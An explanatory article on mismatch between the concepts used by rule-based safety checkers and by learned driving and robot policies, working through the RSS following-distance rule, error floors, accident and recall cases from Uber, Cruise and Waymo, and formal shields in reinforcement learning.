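# Concept mismatch between rule-based safety checkers and the learned policies they guard

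## What is a safety checker, and how can its concepts differ from those of the system it guards?

A safety checker is a component that inspects what a learned system does or proposes to do, and can block, replace or flag it. Driverless cars and some robots have such checkers, and companies that offer chatbots use them to screen users' requests and the model's answers. A rule-based checker uses features that people chose, such as "pedestrian", "lane closed" or "instructions for a weapon". The system it guards learned its behaviour from data, and nothing in its training forces it to use the same features. The chosen features may also leave out the one that makes a given situation dangerous. *Concept mismatch* is any difference between the features a checker uses and those that govern the system's behaviour or make a situation dangerous.

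### The policy and the checker

In this field, a policy is a rule for acting. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a driving policy as a mapping from a description of the surrounding world to a driving command, such as an acceleration for the coming second. A *learned policy* is one that engineers train, usually as a neural network, instead of writing by hand. The term also covers a robot controller that turns camera images into arm movements and a language model that turns a prompt into text.

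Engineers cannot tell from a trained network's weights what it will do in every situation, so many add a separate safety component. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer on board the company's robotaxis. The layer tests every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. It uses AI, so "rule-based" describes the standard it applies and not necessarily its software. The chipmaker Nvidia takes a similar approach in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with driver assistance. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the car's AI system, which handles the whole driving task, runs in parallel with a classical safety system.

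Safety checkers differ in what they monitor, how they define an error and what they do when they find one. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts them by whether they monitor a network's inputs, internal workings or outputs. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to detect a chosen concept, monitors internal workings. For robots, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) separates monitors with an explicit logical specification from those that rely on heuristics. Some checkers only raise an alarm, while the enforcers surveyed in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) also correct the unsafe choice. A shield, for example, uses a formal model of the environment to remove unsafe actions before the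 policy can take them. Mismatch is easiest to study in explicit rules about outputs, because anyone can list the concepts that such a rule contains.

### Predicates and representations

The rule "brake if a vehicle ahead in our lane is too close" depends on three yes-or-no features, called *predicates*: whether there is a vehicle ahead, whether it is in our lane, and whether the gap is too small. Cameras produce pixels and lidar (a laser scanner) produces points in space, so software has to compute the predicates from that data. A checker for a language model likewise has to compute its predicates from sentences.

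A learned policy represents its inputs differently. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) describes an image classifier as two parts in sequence. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called *activations*, and a head turns those numbers into an answer such as "car" or "truck". The pattern of activations for a given input is the network's *representation* of that input. To reason about the classifier in terms of "wheels" or "metallic", people must first find out whether and how such concepts appear in that pattern.

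A learned policy's concepts seldom show up as a single number. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that almost every number in a layer of a robot policy is non-zero at almost every moment, and none has a meaning a person could name. The network represents more quantities than the layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers, and each number mixes parts of several quantities. Ahmed and colleagues trained a second network to separate these quantities, and some of the resulting features matched human concepts such as "gripper near the bowl".

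A single vehicle can use both learned and human-defined concepts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose parts pass learned lists of numbers to one another, and which also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements. The explicit outputs make it possible to validate safety during driving, but the learned lists carry more information. Waymo says it favours large learned models because data, "rather than brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. A rule about vehicles and lanes is a human prior, and its reliability depends on how well those concepts capture the danger.

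### A rule worked through: the safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The condition may mention only the current values of physical quantities, so that a computer can check it immediately. For a car following another, the condition is a minimum gap. When the gap falls below the minimum, the car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

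The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and a_accel is its maximum possible acceleration during that delay. The two braking terms are deliberately asymmetric, with a_min,brake being the gentlest braking the rear car will apply and a_max,brake the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

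Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s², its gentlest braking is 4 m/s² and the front car's hardest is 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed, plus 0.4 m from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking from there at 4 m/s² takes another 57.8 m. The front car, which brakes twice as hard from 20 m/s, stops in 25 m. The rear car therefore needs

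$$d_{\min} \approx 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43\ \text{m}$$

which is a little over two seconds of travel, close to the two-second rule that human drivers learn.

In the proof, the front car brakes harder, so once the two cars have equal speeds it is the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at standstill, and a starting distance above d_min keeps it positive at both points. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that if the rear car has the better brakes, the two cars can overlap partway through the manoeuvre even though their final positions are in the right order. They added a second equation for this case, which does not arise in the example because the front car brakes harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule, with one safety theorem for cars travelling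 in the same direction and another for cars approaching each other.

The guarantee also depends on the chosen parameters. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², for example because it hits something, the proof no longer applies. A designer could remove that assumption by setting a_max,brake to infinity. The rule would then treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow from 43 m to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

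None of this depends on how the policy works, so Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* offers the guarantee for any driving policy. The arithmetic supports this, but only if the inputs are correct. If the front car is stationary and the software estimates its speed as 20 m/s, the rule accepts a gap of 50 m when 68 m is necessary. If the software misses the car or places it in the next lane, the rule requires no gap.

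A small error in measured position can turn "same lane" from true to false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the stopped vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must immediately begin braking at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is at the side of the road, hard braking is unnecessary. The two positions are five metres apart. An error of that size is under 3.5 per cent of the distance and would look excellent in most sensor tests.

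### Four kinds of mismatch

The stopped vehicle is an example of a *misread concept*, in which the rule is right but its predicate gets the wrong value, as when the software places a car stopped in our lane on the hard shoulder. The checker has the concept it needs but measures it wrongly, so better or additional sensors can help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separately engineered sensing systems and a majority vote. If each system misses a danger with probability p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp², where c expresses how strongly the errors tend to coincide. With c = 1 and one miss in 100,000 for each system, the bound is three in ten billion, but this gain depends on c staying small.

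A *missing concept* is a mismatch in which the checker has no predicate that separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane beside it, where the right decision is to take another route or turn round. A checker with predicates only for lanes, gaps and speeds would approve the path past the fire, even though its measurements were correct. Adding more sensing systems would not help, because they would also detect a clear lane. Waymo addresses the problem on the policy side, where a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) can contribute a signal about what the scene means.

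With a *shifted boundary*, the checker and the policy share a concept but draw its limits differently. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a safety margin of 50 cm from assumptions about how fast a person can start and stop. A policy that had learned from cautious drivers might treat anyone within 1.5 metres as in the way. This difference is harmless because the policy gives way before the rule requires it. A shifted boundary can cause harm only when the policy drives on and the checker's boundary also fails to cover the real hazard.

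The last kind is the *unused concept*, where the policy's behaviour does not depend on the concept that the rule names. A policy might slow down whenever brake lights come on ahead, regardless of the distance to the car in front. Of the four kinds, only this one can strictly be a gap in what the policy represents, because the concept may be absent from the activations. It may also be present without affecting what the policy does. Ahmed and colleagues use an experiment to distinguish these two cases. If a feature is active whenever the robot's arm is about to descend, that justifies its label but does not show that the policy acts on it. To test this, they force the feature to a high value while the robot runs and watch whether the arm goes down.

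Their work also shows why the distinction is useful in practice. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker cannot tell whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing. If the feature for "about to close" is active while the one for "near the bowl" is not, the failure fits an error in timing.

A checker that looks only at outputs isn't necessarily weaker because the policy doesn't use its concepts. The following-distance rule measures the gap independently and brakes when the gap is too small, regardless of what the policy responds to. The brake-light policy would fail behind a car with broken brake lights, but the rule would catch the failure. The mismatch matters more if an engineer wants to predict when the policy will fail, or if a monitor searches the activations for a concept the network never formed.

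### Why a missing concept sets a floor on error

When a checker lacks a concept it needs to tell dangerous situations from safe ones, it will make some errors however its rule is refined. Suppose each of the checker's predicates has the same value across 10,000 situations, 20 of which are dangerous. A deterministic rule based on those predicates must give the same answer in all of them. It can stop the car every time, making 9,980 needless stops, or let the car go every time and miss all 20 dangers. Tuning a threshold doesn't help, because all 10,000 situations will still fall on the same side of it.

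Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem. The rule that never stops the car is right in 99.8 per cent of these situations, but its *coverage*, the share of the policy's dangerous failures that the checker prevents, is zero.

Stopping at random does not help either. If the checker stops the car in a random half of the situations, it will catch about 10 of the 20 dangers and cause about 4,990 needless stops. The share of dangers missed and the share of safe cases stopped still add up to one, whatever the probability of stopping. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a general version: where two situations produce identical observations, the two error rates sum to at least one for every procedure, including those that randomise and those that actively gather more observations of the same kind. Statisticians have long called this floor the Bayes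 error, meaning the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the information it has. Transforming the data into features cannot lower it, as *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) points out. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) concludes that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it does not observe the system itself.

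Adding a predicate lowers the minimum sum of the two error rates by the difference between how often it holds in dangerous situations and how often it holds in safe ones. Suppose a smoke detector responds in 15 of the 20 dangerous situations and in 100 of the 9,980 safe ones. A rule that stops the car when the detector responds misses a quarter of the dangerous situations and stops the car in about 1 per cent of the safe ones, so the two rates sum to 0.26 instead of one. The five dangerous situations without smoke remain as hard to detect as before.

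Designers can also avoid the choice. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* describes two ways to do this: show in advance that the system will never enter the ambiguous situations, or permit only actions that are safe under both readings. For example, a robotaxi operator could keep its cars off certain roads, or have them slow down in all 10,000 cases if slowing is safe and has little downside.

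Ice shows how restrictive the cautious option can be. The RSS formula accounts for friction, slope and bends only through its braking parameters. Koopman and colleagues computed the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s. It is about 40 m when both cars have good brakes and a good surface, and about 695 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car is still on a good surface. A checker with one fixed value for braking must either require the long gap even on summer days or accept the short one on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues go further and divide the operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own provably safe distance. This adds the missing predicate, "icy road", but the car must then determine which region it is in, and it can get this wrong. For example, a system that relies on the weather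 report may miss a patch of ice under one wheel track. Adding the predicate is usually still worthwhile, because a designer can measure and reduce such errors.

Many distinctions that a checker lacks have no bearing on safety. A following-distance rule, for example, loses nothing by ignoring the colour of the car ahead. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) states more generally that processing may destroy information without affecting classification. A danger gets past a checker only when the policy proposes a harmful action and the checker's predicates come out as they would in a safe situation. Counting the differences between the two sets of concepts does not show how often both happen together. Evidence from systems in use and under test is needed to establish that, and to learn when a mismatch lets a danger through and when it is harmless.

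## What do driverless-car accidents and recalls show?

Much of the public evidence on how driverless cars misjudge danger comes from accident reports and recall filings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents in depth, and companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An NTSB investigation can draw on the car's software records for each tenth of a second, while a recall filing usually has only a few sentences from the company about the defect. Outsiders can therefore follow Uber's fatal crash of 2018 almost step by step, but can explain only part of why Waymo's robotaxis kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026.

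### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline of system data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s) and was more than 100 metres from her.

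Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, however, the software discarded the earlier positions. It did not predict where an "other" object would go, so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

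The woman's label changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
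| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted her path across it. Two positions and the time between them are enough to calculate any object's velocity. The software had her positions, but it discarded the earlier ones each time it changed its classification of her.

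When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop. When the software did predict a collision, little more than 20 metres remained. Stopping would have taken about 27 metres, even if the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the first instant.

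Uber had a special rule for emergencies in which avoiding a collision required braking beyond its limits. The software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After that second, the software would brake to its limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. In the ideal case, immediate braking at Uber's limit would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph.

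Uber's system consisted of hand-written rules fed by learned labels, not a separate safety checker around an end-to-end learned policy. The crash therefore shows how rules fail when their predicates are wrong, but it can't show how a checker and a policy come to disagree. The main failure was a misread concept, since the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A concept was also missing, as the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next. The one-second suppression was a different kind of fault, because a rule kept the software from acting after it had correctly concluded that a collision was coming.

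The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. Uber relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency, but its software didn't alert her when the suppression began. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the impact.

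### Volvo's simulation of its own emergency brake

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold together as City Safety. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The two companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The emergency brake came on only 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. With no action from the driver, it avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations by slowing the car enough for the woman to walk clear, and it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

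This is good evidence for using a simple, independent check. Volvo's brake did not depend on Uber's labels or tracking history, and it had no one-second delay. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. Uber later made Volvo's systems available while its own system was driving.

The simulation has limits, though. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the model, City Safety identified the pedestrian as soon as she was within radar range and the camera's view, at 50 metres. Uber's software failed at this step. City Safety would also have had to recognise a pedestrian at night and behind a bicycle, and Volvo specified its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brake would have come on. The result therefore supports Volvo's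 braking rule more strongly than its perception. All 20 runs also had a pedestrian on a collision course, so they could not measure how often the system would brake needlessly, which was the problem Uber had been trying to avoid.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

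Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traced the second movement to the company's collision detection subsystem, which detects a crash and chooses what the car does next. Often the car pulls over out of traffic, but sometimes it stays where it is. The choice depends on factors such as who else was involved, whether the impact was frontal or from the side, and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classed the impact as lateral and commanded the car to pull over. The subsystem selects a manoeuvre instead of vetting one that a policy has proposed, so it is not quite a safety checker. But it faces the same difficulty, because it must sort every crash by a short list of features that engineers chose.

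The software misapplied the concept of a "lateral" impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an outside investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct how this happened. The software diagnosed the impact from what it had been tracking just beforehand, but its tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent two seconds earlier. The car's body then hid much of her from its lidar sensors.

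A missing concept may have contributed too. Koopman argues that the car's software did not account for a pedestrian disappearing just after a vehicle hits her. Neither the recall report nor the published engineering analysis, which is redacted, shows whether the subsystem had a predicate for a person under the car. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary, but did not say whether the update added such a predicate or only corrected the impact label.

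Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The sensor data therefore contained evidence of where she was that a checker could in principle have used, but the software lost it between the camera image and the features that its rules used.

Cruder signals that didn't require the software to identify what was there worked better. Although the car had largely lost track of the pedestrian before it hit her, it detected "occupied space" ahead and braked in case it was a person. Uber's software had treated an unknown object much less cautiously. Later, as the pedestrian's trapped body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel began to spin at perhaps 20 mph. The car detected that it was not moving as it should and stopped. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100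 feet.

However, the first of these signals came too late. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The collision checker predicted the collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and the command to brake followed 0.16 seconds later. A checker can therefore fail even when it has the concept it needs, if it applies that concept too slowly.

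Two earlier mismatches helped to create the emergency. As the pedestrian first crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. This difference between the law and the learned policy over when a pedestrian is "in the way" is the clearest shifted boundary in these accidents. If the car had slowed, it would probably have been further back when she fell into its lane.

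The software then predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. According to the investigation that Koopman draws on, it did not account for the possibility of those two colliding, so it lacked the concept of a collision between other road users. A checker that looks only for conflicts with its own car will miss a crash in the next lane, even if that crash is about to throw someone into the car's path.

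Cruise recalled 950 units of its driverless software. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 38 million miles a year, and such a collision would happen between about four times a year and once every two and a half years. A test programme of a few million miles would probably not include one. Cruise needed about three weeks of searching past driving data and running simulations to produce even this wide range.

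### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes, 2026

In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. This was the company's largest group of failures that year, and none involved a collision. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two clusters. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger described a car speeding up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

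The Phoenix entries are consistent with the cars misreading a concept. The cars did not register that a ramp was closed, despite a sign marking the closure. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A checker that gets its predicate "lane closed" from the driving software can enforce the rule "never enter a closed lane" only when that software detects the closure. Suppose the software detects it, but the policy still enters the lane to avoid a slow lorry because it has learned to treat the lorry as the greater danger. The checker would block the manoeuvre. This fault is in how the policy weighs two concepts, and it does not fit any of the four kinds of mismatch well. If the software misses the closure, the checker would approve the path because it would also treat the lane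 as open. Waymo has not published how many of the seven entries were of each type.

Waymo's onboard validation layer, which tests proposed paths against traffic law, should in principle stop a car from entering a closed lane. The June filing contains no information about what the layer did. It may not have had a rule about closed lanes, or it may have had the rule and misclassified the lane as open. Waymo may also have let the car break the rule when the car detected a worse hazard, which would be sensible if the alternative were a crash.

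The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which is sensible when the detection is uncertain. For planned roadworks, Waymo changed its operations to identify closures in advance, without relying on the car to read a sign. All the cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

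The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another software update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released this update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, and that cones marked the lanes the three cars entered.

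California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one of the department's examples, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this incident to 5 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

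On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. It had no final remedy for the closed lanes, so it temporarily kept its cars off freeways. The November filing describes the defect more broadly than the June one, as involving closed lanes rather than construction zones. If the June software checked for signs of construction, it might have missed a lane that the police had closed after an accident, which would be a shifted boundary. This could not explain the three entries of 9 November, because those lanes were closed for construction.

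Another incident that November may involve a missing concept. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Under a rule about lanes, gaps and speeds, the patrol cars could count as slow traffic with room to pass, although they were there to stop anyone from passing. It is unknown whether Waymo's software made this mistake, since the only public evidence is a passing driver's video and the regulator's description.

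### Floods, school buses and police officers

Some failures occur even though the car has recognised the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, covers 3,791 cars and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. The car had the relevant concept and its value was correct, but the response was wrong, so better detection of water would not have helped.

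The filing includes neither the depth that the car estimated nor the level at which it would have stopped, so it can't establish whether this was a shifted boundary, meaning that the policy accepted a higher risk of deep water than a cautious rule would. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather information and changes to its maps to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. As with the freeways, it avoided the situation until it could correct the behaviour.

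School buses are a better candidate for a shifted boundary. American school buses extend a stop arm while children get on and off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The car evidently responded to the bus but stopped responding too early. It might have treated the bus as safe to pass once no child was in view, while the law requires drivers to wait for the arm to retract. It might just as well have misread the arm. Waymo changed the software in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations had happened after Waymo released the change.

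The second recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow an officer's instructions. In that situation, a checker with the rule "stop at red, go at green" would enforce the wrong behaviour unless it also had a predicate for the officer. Waymo's cars could respond to officers, so they had the concept in some form. The recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

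If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, this was a misread concept with the same cause as the failures in Tempe and San Francisco. An instruction to stop remains in force when a van passes in front of the officer, a woman crossing the road keeps moving when the software changes her label, and a pedestrian whom a car has just hit is still nearby when the sensors lose her. Each of these facts outlasts the observation that revealed it, so a predicate computed only from current observations will turn false too early. The conditions in Mobileye's RSS rules mention only current physical quantities, so any memory has to come from the perception software that supplies those quantities. Uber later fixed this weakness by keeping the tracking history, which required no new concept.

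### How common are such failures?

By Waymo's own figures, its overall safety record is much better than a list of its recalls suggests. The company says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. It also says its technology drastically reduces injury crashes compared with similar human driving, according to Claims Journal. A car can have a poor concept of a closed lane and still be safer overall than a human driver, who may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

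The crash rate can also hide a mismatch. By Waymo's count, none of the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to the injury figures. They still put road workers at risk, and California's regulator acted without waiting for an injury. The entries came in clusters, with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. The cars run the same software, so if one wrongly enters a closed lane, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo accordingly estimates in its June filing that 100 per cent of the recalled cars have the defect. The average risk over many miles may be low, but the risk at a particular set of roadworks on a particular night can be high.

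Judging the checkers themselves is harder still, because calculating a checker's coverage requires a count of the failures it stopped as well as those that got through. Recalls mostly provide the second count. Cruise's data come closest to providing both. When NHTSA investigated how the company's cars behaved around pedestrians, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these ended in a collision and three in an injury, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

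The 99.6 per cent figure can't be read as the success rate of Cruise's safeguards, because the summary doesn't separate conflicts that a safety component resolved from those that the ordinary driving software or the pedestrian resolved, or give the number that would have ended in a collision without any intervention. In all five collisions the car had taken avoiding action, so something had detected the danger each time. To learn how much a checker contributes, researchers need to run the same policy with and without it and count the failures in both conditions.

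## When can a shield guarantee safety without looking inside the policy?

A designer can sometimes prove in advance what a shield will prevent. The shield needs a formal model of the environment and a written specification of what counts as unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues worked out the method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Their proof makes no use of what the policy has learned, but it holds only if the model is right and the shield reads the state of the world correctly.

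### From a model of the world to a list of permitted actions

Most work on shields describes the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In reinforcement learning, each step also brings a reward, and the policy learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

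Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whatever the valve's position. A learned policy opens and closes the valve to save energy. The policy is learned because nobody knows beforehand how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

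The designer first writes an abstract model of the tank. It needs only the quantities that affect safety, which are the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved, so it can leave out the heater. The model must include everything the real tank can do, but it may include behaviour the real tank never shows. The designer then writes the safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

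A program then computes the permitted actions by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment, in which the environment may do anything the model allows. The program first marks the states that break the specification as lost. It then marks any state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can push the tank into a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

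The tank game has 602 states, and the result is easy to check by hand. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres may flow in during that time while nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and 3 litres may flow out during that time, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres. A checker that checked only one second ahead would allow both mistakes, because the tank would still be within its limits after the first second.

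At runtime, a shield can act before the policy, giving it a list of permitted actions to choose from, or after it, letting permitted actions through and replacing forbidden ones. The second arrangement also works with an already trained policy, without changing it.

A policy trained with a shield may never learn to avoid dangerous actions itself. In one version of the training, a dangerous action that the policy proposes gets the same reward as the safe action the shield replaces it with, so the policy isn't penalized for proposing it. Even when training does penalize such proposals, the final policy may still make some. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield after training.

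### Why the guarantee holds for any policy

Suppose the tank starts in a state that is not lost. Every such state has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to other states that are not lost. The tank therefore never breaks the specification, however the policy chooses among the permitted actions. This holds even if the policy responds to the time of day or the hum of the heater, or if an attacker wrote it to flood the building. *Follow the STARs* (2025) accordingly describes shields as treating existing policies as a black box.

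Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far exists in which that action could lead to a violation, whatever the policy did next. A more permissive shield therefore could not guarantee safety.

Unused concepts and shifted boundaries do no harm here, as with the RSS following-distance rule, because the shield gets the water level from its own input and its own boundary covers the hazard.

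A shield can still fail when concepts are missing or misread. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), explains that a shield does not protect a policy from dangers that the shield's model classifies as harmless, and does not make a camera system's labels more accurate.

Sometimes the environment visibly violates the model, for example when water flows in faster than the model allows. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the controller automatically wins the game once a violation occurs. Taken literally, this means the shield permits every action from then on. A practical system would need an alarm or an emergency stop for this case, and the proof does not cover either.

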